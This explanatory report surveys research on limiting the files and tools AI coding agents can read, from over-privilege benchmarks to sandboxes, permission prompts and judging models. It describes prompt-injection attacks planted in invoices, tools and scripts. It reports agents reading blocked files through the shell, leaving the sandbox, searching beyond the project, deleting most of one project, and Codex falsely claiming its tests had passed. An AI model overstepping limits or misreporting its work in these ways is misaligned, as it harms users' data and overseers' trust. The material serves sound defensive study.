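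Suppose one invoice in a million happens to contain wording that always makes the agent open the bank statement. The agent then opens the statement in 0.0001% of runs on average, and will almost certainly not open it in 300 ordinary runs. An attacker who finds the wording can put it in every invoice, and the agent will open the statement every time. More ordinary runs don't help much, because they sample the inputs that people usually send. Tests with deliberate attacks are more informative, but they cover only the attacks that the testers thought of.

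A limit on the reachable set, by contrast, holds however rare or common an input is.

### How often programs have or use more than they need

Excess permissions were common before AI agents. In *Android Permissions Demystified* (2011), Felt and colleagues examined 940 Android apps. They tested which operating system functions required which permissions, then compared the functions each app called with the permissions it requested. About a third of the apps requested at least one permission they didn't need. Poor documentation seemed to be a common cause, because developers often had to guess which permission a function required.

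That study compared the access apps were granted with the access they needed by analysing their code, without any record of what the apps had read. This works for an app because its code determines what it can need. An agent's needs depend on the request, so researchers studying agents also have to specify tasks.

Wu and colleagues collected 110,046 Skills from public marketplaces and kept 68,312 after removing duplicates and unusable entries. SkillScope identified 8,328 with suspicious actions and confirmed 6,590 as over-privileged, or 9.6% of the 68,312. On a sample of 200 labelled by hand, its F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, was 94.53%. The 9.6% can't be compared directly with the third of Android apps, because it covers sending data and running commands as well as reading, and a single generated request can be enough for a Skill to count.

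#### ToolPrivBench

Other studies give a model several tools and record which one it chooses. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) introduces ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with six tools, three with narrow rights and three with broad ones. For a question about a calendar, for example, a narrow tool might read only the calendar, while a broad one could also open emails and files. Two language models and then human reviewers checked that every tool could complete its task alone.

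When a model chose a narrow tool, the simulation could return a temporary fault such as a connection error. The model then had up to five turns to try again, change tools or stop. A case counted as over-privileged if the model used a broad tool before trying every narrow one.

Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of cases. Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, at 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. In the cases where the broad tool exposed more data than necessary, rates ranged from 1.0% for Claude 4.6 Sonnet to 54.5% for Qwen3-8B.

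Failures made the models more likely to choose broad tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in five cases, in 13 after one narrow tool had failed, and in 35 after two had failed. A third narrow tool was still available, and the connection errors had nothing to do with access rights, though a person might also try something different after two such errors. An agent with broad rights may therefore read narrowly for a long time, then use those rights for the first time on a day when the network is unreliable.

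#### FORTIS

*FORTIS* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports higher rates for ten models. In 600 cases, a model had to choose one of 20 skills for a request about email, shopping or files. In another 1,543, it received a skill and had to choose tools without exceeding what the skill permitted. Each skill and tool had a privilege level from 0 to 4 that the model couldn't see. The prompts for choosing a skill didn't ask for the least powerful option.

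| Task | Lowest failure rate | Highest failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a skill | 35.5% (Claude Opus 4.7) | 52.7% (GPT-5.4) |
| Choosing tools | 45.2% (Qwen 3.6-Max) | 66.6% (GPT-5.4) |

These figures overstate how often the models took too much access, because an empty or unreadable answer also counts as a failure. GPT-5.4 gave such an answer in 22.8% of the tool cases. Without those answers, its rate drops from the highest of the ten models to the lowest, at 43.8%. The definition of over-privileged is also strict, since it covers choosing any tool outside the smallest sufficient set, even one with a low privilege level.

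Models also chose too few tools. In 26.5% of cases, Claude Opus 4.7 chose only permitted tools but left out some it needed. It picked exactly the right tools in 26.1% of cases and failed in the other 47.4%.

ToolPrivBench gives the clearer evidence of unnecessary access, since any of its narrow tools is enough for the task. Neither study measures how much private data an agent reads in real work, and both used models since superseded. But the models differed greatly, so changing an agent's model may change how much it reads even if its access rights stay the same.

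### Policies derived from logs

If a program leaves 99.7% of its rights unused, an obvious remedy is to remove those unused rights. Tools for this have existed for years. AppArmor, an access-control system for Linux, has a mode that records forbidden actions without blocking them, and a companion program that suggests rules from that record. Ana could run her agent in such a mode for a month and then allow only what it had read.

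The rule of three also explains why such a policy later blocks legitimate reads. Suppose the agent opens a table of exchange rates only when an invoice is in dollars, which happens in 1% of runs. The probability that the table never appears in the log is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37% after 100 runs

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5% after 300 runs.

If a program needs a file in 1% of its runs, it will probably read that file at least once in 300 runs, so a policy based on those runs will probably allow it. But if the program has 40 such files, each needed independently, about two of them on average will be missing from the policy. These are often the files for unusual situations, such as the end of the tax year or recovery after an error, so the program may fail when failure would harm its user most.

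A log-based policy can also be too broad. In the train-ticket example, the log lists 120 files, so the policy would permit the 111 unnecessary reads along with the nine necessary ones. If an attack took place during the recorded month, the policy would also permit whatever the attacker made the agent read. Someone therefore has to review the log before turning it into rules.

The policy must also work for future requests. A list of last month's invoices excludes invoices that arrive next month. Allowing the whole folder includes them, but it also allows files there that the agent has never opened. No log can show whether the folder is the right boundary, because that depends on what Ana will ask for.

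Agents make it harder to base a read policy on a log of past reads, because different models and harnesses read different amounts for the same task. In the study by Kohler and colleagues, GPT-5.4 in the OpenCode harness made more than twice as many tool calls as the other combinations, including many more file reads. It also produced the most accurate coefficients. A policy based on the log of an agent that read less might have blocked reads that contributed to that accuracy.

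Developers can also use logs to decide what to block. The company Superconductor found from its work logs that an agent in a coding test had used GitHub's command-line tool to search for the original solution. Blocking only that command would have left other ways to find the solution. Superconductor responded by removing later commits and leftover references from the repository before each run and blocking some direct web access. Unlike Cursor's single-commit repositories, its version keeps the history up to the start of the task, so agents can still look up when a bug appeared.

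## Read limits in current AI coding agents

Most people who use a coding agent use the read limits its vendor chose. Coding agents' reads are hard to limit because the compilers, package managers and test programs they run need files from all over the disk. Vendors have mostly let their agents read widely and restricted what they can change and where they can connect.

### Three layers of control

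Suppose Ana's agent is working on her web shop's code in /home/ana/shop, and the model requests to read her bank statement. The limits that apply depend on how the model makes the request.

When a coding agent calls a built-in file tool, the harness receives the exact path before it opens anything. A rule can then allow the read, refuse it or require the user's approval.

When the model requests a shell command, the harness receives only a line of text, which a filter compares with a list of patterns. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) compared six harnesses and found large differences in these lists. Codex has 120 default rules in about 4,700 lines of code, Copilot in VS Code has 122 in about 5,600, and Cursor has none. Even a long list can miss a harmful command, because many differently worded commands can read the same file.

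A sandbox can also restrict the command while it runs, but it may not cover the whole agent. According to Anthropic's documentation of October 2026, Claude Code's sandbox applies only to shell commands and the programs they start. The built-in file tools follow permission rules instead, while hooks and local MCP servers run with the user's full access.

Where Ana writes a rule affects what it blocks. If she forbids Claude Code's file tool to read her bank folder, the harness also adds that folder to the sandbox's blocked paths, as Anthropic explained in June. But a read block in the sandbox settings does not apply to the file tool, according to the University of Vermont's guide to these controls.

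### What each agent can read by default

The Claude Code entries in this table come from Anthropic's documentation from August and October 2026, and the Codex sandbox entries come from OpenAI's documentation from May to July. The rest come from a September 2026 comparison by Zhong and colleagues.

| Agent | File tools inside the project | File tools outside the project | Sandbox for shell commands | If the sandbox is missing or blocks a command |
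|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Can read | Need approval in Manual mode, can read in auto mode | Off | Runs commands without a missing sandbox, and may retry a blocked command outside it |
| Codex | Can read | Need approval | On | Warns at startup if a Linux component is missing, and asks before running a command outside the sandbox |
| Gemini CLI | Can read | Cannot read | Off | Runs permitted commands with the user's rights |
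| Cursor | Can read | Can read | On | Offers to rerun a blocked command without the sandbox |
| Copilot in VS Code | Can read | Cannot read | Off | Runs permitted commands with the user's rights |

Gemini CLI and Copilot have the strictest file tools, but neither sandboxes shell commands by default. A command that passes the command filter, or that the user approves, can therefore open any file the user's account can.

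#### Claude Code

Claude Code's optional sandbox limits writing much more than reading. In June 2026, sandboxed commands could write only to the working directory but could read almost the entire computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. Anthropic's October documentation describes the same broad read access, but says commands can now also write to a temporary folder and any directories the user has added. The sandbox has no built-in list of credentials to hide, so users have to name each file themselves.

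The October documentation also describes a setting, blockReadsOutsideWorkingDirectories, that stops sandboxed commands from reading the home folder and other places that hold user files, with some exceptions. Ana has to turn it on.

Outside the sandbox, the permission mode determines which reads need approval. According to Anthropic's security page of August 2026, the harness in Manual mode prompts the user before its file tools read anything outside the project. It runs a set of read-only shell commands with broader read access without a prompt. In auto mode, a second model reviews actions in place of the user, and the file tools read outside the project without a prompt. The user's plan and settings determine which mode a session starts in.

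When the sandbox blocks a command, the model may try to rerun it outside the sandbox. In Manual mode, Ana sees a prompt labelled "unsandboxed". In auto mode, the second model approves or rejects the retry, and in a mode that bypasses permissions, the retry runs without a prompt. Any rule Ana has already written to allow that kind of command also allows the retry. She can turn retries off, and a separate setting stops Claude Code from starting when its sandbox is unavailable. On Windows, the sandbox works only inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux programs.

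#### Codex

By default, Codex runs commands in a sandbox where they have no network access and can write only to the project and temporary folders, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of May 2026. The agent can still read the web through a search tool, which by default returns results from an index OpenAI maintains instead of fetching live pages. This makes it harder for an attacker to get the agent to read a new page, though OpenAI advises treating the results as untrusted.

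OpenAI's *Permissions*, as of July 2026, describes permission profiles for Codex, a beta feature that can block access to the whole disk and then allow access to the project and a minimal set of system files. Unless someone selects a profile, Codex normally uses its older sandbox settings, which let commands read the full file system.

Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* reports that in April 2026 Codex could read almost anything on the computer regardless of configuration, although OpenAI's documentation said users could restrict what it read. The July description is newer, so Duke's finding may no longer hold. Someone relying on a profile should first test whether it blocks a forbidden read.

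Codex is stricter than Claude Code about a profile it can't enforce. On macOS, it refuses to run the command, and on Linux and Windows it refuses combinations of rules that the system doesn't support. OpenAI's *Sandbox* says that if bubblewrap is missing on Linux, Codex warns the user at startup and tries its own helper, which needs permission to create user namespaces.

#### Agents in the cloud

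A vendor's cloud service gives an agent much narrower access, because the user's home folder isn't there. Codex's cloud version runs in a container that can't reach the user's machine. Passwords and keys that the user configures are available while the container installs software, but OpenAI removes them before the agent starts. Anthropic runs each cloud session in a separate virtual machine and gives it a limited credential in place of the user's GitHub token. An agent in either service couldn't read Ana's bank statement unless she had put it in the project.

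### What 290 public reports show

Zhong and colleagues also collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026. Of these, 205 were GitHub issues, and the rest came from social media, product forums, blogs and the US government's database of software flaws. The researchers left out duplicates and cases in which the user had asked for the destructive action.

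The researchers classed 158 of the 290 reports as incidents with confirmed harm, 49 as exploits with a demonstrated attack, and 83 as weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. They first labelled 100 reports by hand to define the categories. An agent then labelled all 290, and the researchers reviewed its work and refined the definitions.

Among the incidents and exploits, 44% involved unwanted writing, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets, such as access keys and login credentials. The study also sorted all 290 reports by cause, and a report could have several causes.

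| Cause | Reports | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rules on file tools didn't apply to shell commands | 77 | The harness refused a read through the file tool, and the agent read the same file through the shell |
| A filter judged a command's wording, not its effect | 52 | A permitted command did something the filter's designers hadn't expected |
| The sandbox didn't suit the work | 41 | The sandbox blocked a project's tests, or left a secret readable inside it |
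| The model went beyond the task | 50 | Asked to find a file in the project, the agent searched the whole home folder |
| The model followed an attacker's instructions | 21 | Text on a web page led the agent to leak secrets |

Most of these reports don't involve an attacker. In the home-folder example, the model understood the request but searched far outside the project. A read limit would have stopped that search.

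In the 41 sandbox reports, some sandboxes blocked legitimate work, such as building the project or using the graphics processor, while others let the agent reach data it could misuse. Relaxing a sandbox to allow the blocked work can expose more of this data.

None of these numbers is a rate, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without trouble. Claude Code appears in 97 reports and Copilot in 28, but that doesn't show which is safer. Harm that people notice is also more likely to be reported. A user whose home folder disappears will probably complain, but may not notice a stolen key, because copying it leaves the original file unchanged. Where the researchers knew whether the user had noticed the harm, 8% of users had not. Security researchers reported those cases, most of which involved stolen credentials. Leaks could therefore be more common than their 17% share of the reports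 suggests, although security researchers also search for them deliberately, which would raise that share.

### Approval fatigue

Harnesses often ask the user to decide uncertain cases. In *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows*, OpenAI engineer Wiesen writes that Codex had no Windows sandbox in September 2025. Windows users had to either approve nearly every command, including reads, or let Codex run everything without restrictions.

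People who see the same approval prompt many times tend to stop reading it. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, by the company's red team (staff who attack its own systems to find weaknesses), warns that developers may approve risky actions out of habit. Zhong and colleagues describe users who approve everything or switch to a "YOLO mode" with no prompts. Reading the prompt may not help much either. If Ana approves a build command and one of the project's dependencies contains hostile code, the prompt doesn't show that the build will read her private key.

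Sandboxes can reduce the number of permission prompts because commands inside the boundary can run without approval. Anthropic reports that sandboxing cut these prompts by 84% in its own internal use, but this figure doesn't measure how many leaks sandboxing prevented.

Broad read access probably accounts for part of that reduction. A sandbox that hid most of the disk would block more commands, and each blocked command could trigger a permission prompt.

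Another approach is to have a model answer the approval prompts. Codex can send approval requests to a reviewing agent, which looks for signs that a command is searching for credentials or sending data out. But according to OpenAI, the agent reviews only actions that already need approval. If the sandbox lets a command read Ana's private key, the agent doesn't review that read.

### When two checks leave a gap

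Using several layers is safer only if at least one of them checks each access. Roy (2026), in *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not*, describes a case where this failed. Roy uses a coding agent on a program that simulates fluid flow. Some of the program's files can contain unpublished models, and others have licences that forbid passing on the algorithms. The compiler has to read these files to build the program, but the agent must not, because whatever it reads goes into a transcript that leaves the machine.

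Like Claude Code, Roy's harness uses permission rules for its tools and a sandbox for shell commands. Roy considered 15 ways the contents of a protected file could reach the model and worked out which check would block each one.

| Check that would refuse the read | Ways of reading (of 15) |
|---|---|
| Both | 2 |
| Sandbox only | 7 |
| Permission rules only | 1 |
| Neither | 5 |

In the five uncovered cases, the agent reads the file through another program that the rules allow it to run. These are failures of complete mediation. The container doesn't prevent them, because the protected files are part of the project it makes available to the agent.

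The checks also can't express the rule Roy wants. The compiler runs under the agent's account, as a child process of the agent's shell. Both programs open the same file, but the compiler turns it into machine code on the same computer, while the agent sends its text to a model. The permission rules check paths and the wording of commands, and the sandbox checks paths, but neither checks where the contents will go.

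Roy inferred most of the table from documentation. He saw two of the 15 reads refused in practice and did not try the other 13. He classified all 15 by himself, for one installation, so the figure of five out of 15 does not measure how often an attack would succeed.

His experience maintaining the rules is more direct evidence. Over five weeks, a list that protected the same two paths grew from 14 rules to 586. The last revision added 30 rules but no new command names. It fixed an omission that let 15 commands read a protected file even though they could not read a protected folder. The rule language had no way to require the same protection for both.

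The rules also blocked harmless work. In seven weeks, the harness blocked 64 requests, 54 of which chained several commands. Only one command in each chain had triggered a rule, but the harness blocked the whole chain.

Roy considers putting the protected files under a second account and letting the agent request a build through a separate program. That program would have to filter the compiler's output, because error messages can quote the protected code. If the program returned only "passed" or "failed", each build would reveal at most one bit, as in the payroll example, but the agent could no longer use error messages to correct its edits.

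Other products have similar gaps. Roy quotes Cursor as saying that its terminal and MCP tools can't block access to files on its ignore list, and GitHub as saying that Copilot's agent mode doesn't support content exclusion. A user who has hidden a file from one part of such a product may wrongly assume that the agent can't read it.

#### Tests on three agents

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-0 by Default*, tested Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI in 13 experiments. (Ring 0 is the most privileged processor mode, in which an operating system's kernel runs.) They found that access checks apply to individual tools rather than the agent's whole process. When a file tool refused to write a file, the agent could write it through the shell. This experiment tested only writing, but the study of public reports includes the same failure for reads in its first row of causes.

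Two other findings also matter for read limits. An agent that starts a second agent passes on its own permissions, so a helper that only needs to look up one function may be able to read everything its parent can. A model that reviews permissions receives text that the agent controls, so if hostile text has misled the agent, some of that text may also reach the reviewer. The experiments tested whether each boundary held but did not measure how often attackers get past it.

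### The dispute over broad reads

One reason to leave reads unrestricted is that agents often need files outside the project folder. Programs read settings in the user's home folder, package managers keep downloads there, and many developers work on several projects at once. OpenAI considered AppContainer, a Windows isolation mechanism that blocks most file reads by default, but rejected it because Codex needs the user's programming tools, Git settings and stored dependencies.

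Willison argues that an attacker can steal data through an agent only if the agent can read private data, takes in text the attacker can influence, and can send data out, all three together. A coding agent can hardly avoid text written by strangers, since it reads other people's code and documentation. If it also needs to read widely, the natural choice is to limit outgoing traffic.

Both vendors' defaults fit this reasoning. Codex gives commands no network access, and Claude Code's sandbox starts with an empty list of allowed sites. OpenAI's internal Codex setup allows only expected destinations and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

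The argument depends on closing every way for data to leave, and most useful agents have at least one. Anthropic warns that an agent with network access can still leak what it can read, whatever form of isolation is used. Even without network access, an agent could copy a key into a test file, which Ana might publish with the rest of her code the following week.

A leak is also permanent. Ana can restore a deleted file from a backup, but Zhong and colleagues point out that nobody can make a leaked credential unread. If she knows about the leak, she can replace the credential, but she has no way to replace leaked bank history.

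Willison's three conditions concern data theft, so removing one of them doesn't prevent other harm from broad read access. An agent with no way to send data out can still include the wrong files in a total or find the answer to a coding test in the project's history.

NVIDIA's red team ranks read limits below limits on writing and network access. Its guidance makes three controls mandatory:

- blocking network access to arbitrary sites
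- blocking writes outside the project
- blocking writes to the agent's configuration files, wherever they are

NVIDIA puts preventing reads outside the project first in a longer list of recommended controls. Ranking read limits below limits on writes and network connections makes sense for attacks that take over a machine, because an attacker usually has to write a file or open a connection to keep control. But NVIDIA's plan for applying the controls would limit reads too, because it denies every action that no rule allows unless the user approves it. Its example of an exception is permission to read one particular login key.

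Limiting reads to the project wouldn't protect every secret, since developers often keep access keys in the project itself. NVIDIA therefore also recommends letting programs use secrets without revealing them to the agent. Claude Code can do this by giving sandboxed commands a placeholder instead of the real key. Its proxy then inserts the key into requests to approved sites, and must decrypt the traffic to do this. This protects keys that a program only needs to send, but not documents that the agent has to understand.

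Narrow read limits can also lead users to make broad exceptions. makandra's *Restricting Claude Code's sandbox configuration* recommends settings that block the home folder and then reopen parts of it. The same settings run Git commands outside the sandbox, where the block doesn't apply.

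## Setting an agent's read limits for each task

Suppose Ana gives her agent three jobs in one week. On Monday it totals the invoices, so it needs to read one folder. On Tuesday it converts the dollar invoice, so it needs an exchange rate from outside that folder. On Wednesday it checks which customers have paid, so it must read her bank statement.

No fixed limit suits all three days. If the agent can read only the invoices folder, it fails on Tuesday and Wednesday. If it can also read the bank statement, an attacker can use a hostile invoice to exploit that access on Monday, when the agent doesn't need it. People who run into a tight limit may also remove it. Zhong and colleagues found a fixed policy that didn't fit the work in 130 of their 290 public reports. In one, a Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted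 90% of the project.

The alternative is to decide during or just before each task. Researchers have tested four ways to do this.

| Approach | Who decides | When | Does the same request always get the same answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rights computed from the task | A classifier or a planning program | Before the task or before each step | Yes, if the software and the wording stay the same |
| A question to the user | Ana | When a program tries to open a file | Only after Ana turns her answer into a rule |
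| A model that judges system calls | A second language model | When no rule covers the call | Not reliably |
| Instructions and labels | The agent's own model | Whenever it picks an action | No, and nothing enforces the choice |

### Rights computed from the task

Many companies give an agent every permission its department might ever need. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested a system that narrows these permissions for each task. It grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

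- The department's fixed list includes the permission.
- A small language model, trained as a classifier, predicts from the task description that the task needs it.
- No rule forbids it in combination with the other permissions. One rule, for example, takes away web requests if the agent can also read the database.

The test used 600 written tasks from an invented company with six departments. Each task had a label showing which of 15 permissions it needed. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100. Each permission counted for one to three points depending on its risk, and an agent with all 15 had 31 points.

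| What limits the permissions | Average share of the 31 points removed |
|---|---|
| The department's list alone | 27.9% |
| The classifier alone | 84.2% |
| Both | 84.4% |

The classifier's result is close to the best possible. It left an average of 4.89 points per task, of which 4.36, or 14% of the total, were for permissions the task needed. Even a perfect classifier could therefore have removed at most about 86%, and this one left only 0.53 points for unneeded permissions.

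But the score also rises when the system removes a permission that the task needs. With both limits in place, 23% of tasks lacked at least one needed permission. Before the experiment, Noyan had set a standard for real use, which included withholding a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks. No setting of the classifier met the full standard. In a comparison with a larger model, Claude Haiku 4.5, the small classifier withheld a needed permission in 21% of tasks and granted an unneeded one in 23%, while the larger model did so in 11% and 42%, respectively.

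The permissions are also too coarse for Ana's purposes. A classifier of this kind could let her agent read files on Monday without letting it send email, but permission to read files would also cover the bank statement. Noyan found the same problem with database access, which accounted for 34% of the remaining unneeded points. A better classifier can't fix a permission that covers both harmless and sensitive data, so Noyan suggests splitting such permissions by sensitivity.

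#### Showing tools only when the task needs them

The system in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive* (Iyer and Babu, 2026) recalculates the agent's rights before every step. It changes which tools the model sees, and the harness blocks any tool that isn't on the current list. Each tool's description lists the facts it requires, the facts it produces and its level of risk. A tool that changes something also needs certain facts to authorise it.

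Let F be the tools that could come next on the best route to the user's goal, s the facts established so far, and A(t) the facts that authorise tool t. The visible tools are then

V = {t in F : t is low-risk, or A(t) ⊆ s}.

For example, a user asks the agent to write and send a reply to Dana's email about the budget. The agent first gets a tool for searching mail, then one for reading it, then one for writing a draft. It gets the sending tool only after the recipient has been confirmed. If the user asks only for a summary of the email, the agent never gets the sending tool.

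Iyer and Babu tested this with 240 planted instructions, using a simple artificial agent that obeyed every instruction if it could see the necessary tool. All the attacks succeeded when the agent could see every tool. When it could see only the next useful tools, 25% succeeded without the authorisation check and none succeeded with it. Seven commercial and open models gave the same results of 25% and zero. The 25% follows from the test's design, because 20 of the 80 underlying tasks offered a dangerous shortcut.

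The protection depends on where the authorising facts come from. When the planted text could forge them, the attack success rate rose back to 25%. In the test, reading an email can confirm the recipient because Iyer and Babu assume that the confirmation comes from verified details of the message, not from its text. A real mail tool would have to keep those details separate from the text, or an attacker's email could confirm the attacker's own address.

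Read limits have a further gap because read-only tools count as low-risk and need no authorisation. On Monday, Ana's agent would have a file-reading tool for the invoices and could also use it to open the bank statement. Ana could prevent this by making the bank folder readable only through a separate tool that requires her confirmation.

#### When the task description is wrong or hostile

Both systems work from the user's request, so an instruction hidden in an invoice can't simply change the task to gain more rights. PAuth, which derives the expected calls from a signed task, has the same advantage. The weak point is the task description. If Ana writes "sort out the March accounts", the classifier has to infer whether that includes the bank statement. If she pastes a customer's email into her request, text the customer wrote becomes part of the task description.

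Noyan accepts that the classifier will grant too much access if someone has tampered with the description. All 600 tasks were harmless, so the study doesn't show how often this would happen. Iyer and Babu assume that an attacker can't change the user's goal.

If the classifier fails, the department's list and the rules on combinations still apply. Without the classifier, the combination rules cut the risk points on three departments' lists by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one of the two permissions that the rules forbid together, but the department's list contained both. Noyan therefore proposes applying the rules during the run, so that the system would refuse a web request only if the agent had already read the database, but has not yet tested this.

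### A question at the moment of access

Ana knows her files better than a classifier does, but she can't predict every file a task will need. Zhong and colleagues built YoloFS, a Linux file system that prompts her when a task needs another file. It sits between the agent's commands and the real disk. Changes to files go into a holding area, where Ana can review them and discard any she doesn't want. Reads can't be undone, so YoloFS has to allow or refuse them before they happen.

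Each path has one of five policies:

| Policy | Reading | Writing |
|---|---|---|
| allow | Permitted | Permitted |
| write-ask | Permitted | Asks the user |
| read-only | Permitted | Refused |
| ask | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| deny | Refused | Refused |

A path without a policy of its own inherits the one from the nearest folder above it that has one. In outline, Ana's rules might be:

```
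/home/ana            ask
/home/ana/invoices   read-only
/home/ana/.ssh       deny
```

YoloFS then lets the agent read every invoice but blocks it from opening the private keys in .ssh. The agent needs her permission to read any other file in her home folder.

On Tuesday, the agent looks for the exchange rate in the bank statement:

1. A program calls "open" on /home/ana/bank/statement.pdf. The nearest rule is the one for /home/ana, which is "ask".
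2. YoloFS pauses the program and shows Ana the path, the operation and the program's name.
3. Ana allows or refuses the read. She can also turn her answer into a rule, which takes effect immediately and applies to later sessions too.
4. The program receives the file or an error. If Ana doesn't answer in time, YoloFS refuses.

The agent can't answer the question or change the rules. Ana also learns more from the question than from an ordinary approval prompt, because it shows the file a program is trying to open and not just a command.

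The question doesn't show Ana why the program wants the file. She sees the same question whether the agent is opening her statement to find an exchange rate or because an invoice contained an instruction to open it. She can tell the difference only if she knows what the task requires. The agent can also see the names of her files in a folder set to "ask", because listing a folder's contents needs no permission.

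Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS on 112 routine tasks and counted how often the user had to act before the agent could continue. Each task involved a single operation, such as reading, copying or deleting a file, and some of the files were outside the project.

| System | Tasks completed correctly | User actions per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code alone | 98% | 0.9 |
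| Codex | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

Most of the improvement over Claude Code alone came from work inside the project, where YoloFS never prompted the user and Claude Code did so 0.8 times per task. Outside the project, YoloFS averaged 0.9 prompts per task and Claude Code 1.1. Codex prompted as rarely as YoloFS, but each of its prompts covered a whole command rather than a single path.

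The test provides little evidence of how well people would use YoloFS. A program played the user and always chose "allow", along with "don't ask again" where possible, so the results don't show how an agent handles a refusal or whether a person would spot a suspicious request. Longer tasks could also touch dozens of separate folders and trigger many more permission prompts, which would bring back approval fatigue.

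### A model that judges each system call

Joos and Pradel (2026), in *AgentBouncer*, have a second language model decide in the user's place. Their system pauses the system calls that the agent's tools make, such as opening a file or starting a program, and sends web requests through a proxy. It then checks each request in this order:

1. If the model has already decided the same request during this run, the system reuses that decision.
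2. If a preset rule covers the request, the system applies the rule.
3. If the model has earlier approved everything in a folder above the file, the system allows the request.
4. Otherwise, the model decides. It receives the user's task, the current tool call, the agent's stated reason for the call and the requested operation.

The model judges whether the operation is necessary for the task and whether it is safe. Under its instructions, it must refuse any unsafe operation, however necessary it seems, and allow any operation that is both safe and clearly necessary. The less necessary any other operation seems, the more certain the model must be that it is safe before allowing it.

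On Monday, one of Ana's tools would load its shared libraries under a preset rule. The model would probably approve reading the first invoice and could extend that approval to the whole folder, so later invoices wouldn't need a decision. It should refuse access to the bank statement, which isn't needed for the total. On Wednesday, it could allow the tool to read the statement because Ana had asked which customers had paid.

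The preset rules and saved decisions make this practical. A coding task involved 28,167 decisions on average, and only 7.8 of them reached the model. Joos and Pradel estimate that sending every request to the model would have taken about 25 hours and cost $13 per task. With the rules and saved decisions, the system added 47 seconds and about a third of a cent.

#### The 340 attacks

Joos and Pradel combined 85 harmful goals with real coding tasks and tried four attacks on each one. They put instructions in the task text, supplied a tool that secretly did more than its description said, planted a script on the machine with an instruction to run it, or hid code that ran during normal work in the project. They also ran 85 coding tasks without an attack.

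| Protection | Successful attacks | Coding tasks solved when there was no attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.41% | 71.47% |
| AgentBouncer | 10.59% | 72.94% |
| AgentBouncer's preset rules alone | 0% | 8.24% |

The rise in solved tasks is about one task in 85, so it is probably chance. The last row shows how badly a fixed policy can fit open-ended work, but it isn't a fair test of fixed limits in general. The preset rules blocked everything they didn't allow, including every attempt to edit the project. An ordinary sandbox lets a coding agent edit the project, so the agent would have solved more tasks.

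Blocking calls before they take effect clearly helped. AgentSentinel, an earlier system that watches events and stops the program afterwards, let 33.82% of the attacks succeed. In 24 cases, it stopped the program only after the full harm was done. Stopping late is especially useless against reads, because the program already has the data.

#### The attacks that remained

Most of the 36 successful attacks took a step that didn't look clearly harmful, such as reading a possibly sensitive file without sending it anywhere. In one group of attacks, a program tried to read a configuration file and post its contents to an outside server. The model allowed the read in three of the four versions but refused to send the data in all four.

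This stops the theft but doesn't keep the file private from the agent. If the model let Ana's agent read her bank statement on Monday, the text could reach the company that runs the agent's model, and the figures could end up in the invoice total. AgentBouncer might still stop the agent from posting the statement to an attacker's website.

Saved approvals can also cover too much. In one run, the model allowed a harmless command to read a file about the processor and extended that approval to everything under /sys, a large folder of system information. A malicious tool later read a different setting in that folder without another check. This kind of error accounted for two of the 36 successful attacks.

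The overall success rate of 10.59% is a poor estimate of what a determined attacker could achieve. The attacks fell into 17 categories of 20 attacks each, and all 36 successes came from just six categories. An attacker who knew this would choose from those six, where 30% of attacks succeeded.

Attackers can also influence some of the text that the judging model receives. The two methods that put instructions in the task text succeeded 14.12% of the time, compared with 7.06% for the other two. If the sandbox doesn't contain the bank statement, the agent can't open it, however persuasive the instruction is. The sandbox may have a flaw, but an attacker would have to break its enforcement, whereas a convincing reason can be enough to get past a judging model.

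### Telling the agent about its limits

The easiest approach is to tell the agent what it may do. Many teams put a rules file in their project, a page of instructions that coding agents read when they start. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) compared such a file with an enforced limit.

Dhuri wrote a 278-word rules file and gave it to Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode running a DeepSeek model. The agents worked on small programming projects, and Dhuri scored their work with tests they couldn't see. Three of the agents also faced four kinds of temptation. In one, a file the task didn't require contained a powerful access token. In another, the project documented a web address but marked it as off limits. For the three temptations that involved web requests, a filter between the agent and the service had a fixed list of forbidden requests. The rules file for these runs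 included an extra rule about the temptation.

| Runs behind the filter | Runs with a forbidden attempt | Attempts that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Without the rules file | 3 of 45 | 0 |
| With the rules file | 2 of 45 | 0 |

OpenCode made all five attempts, which are too few to show whether the file helped. Because of a mistake in Dhuri's script, the agents never faced these temptations with the rules file and without the filter, so the effect of the file alone is unknown. When the agents had a neutral file and no filter, forbidden requests reached the service in 7 of 45 runs. One result suggests that the file can matter. In all five runs without the file, OpenCode found a token and the service received it. With the file, OpenCode tried to use a found token in only one of five runs, and the filter blocked the request.

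The file also unexpectedly lowered Codex's score on the hidden tests from 99.0% to 67.7%, while the other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. One line of the file required certain operations to carry a key that prevents the same request from taking effect twice. Another required the agent to do exactly what the task specified. Codex added the key where the task didn't require it, and the hidden tests failed. In 11 of its 36 steps, Codex reported that the work was complete and all tests had passed, although it had passed fewer than half of the hidden tests.

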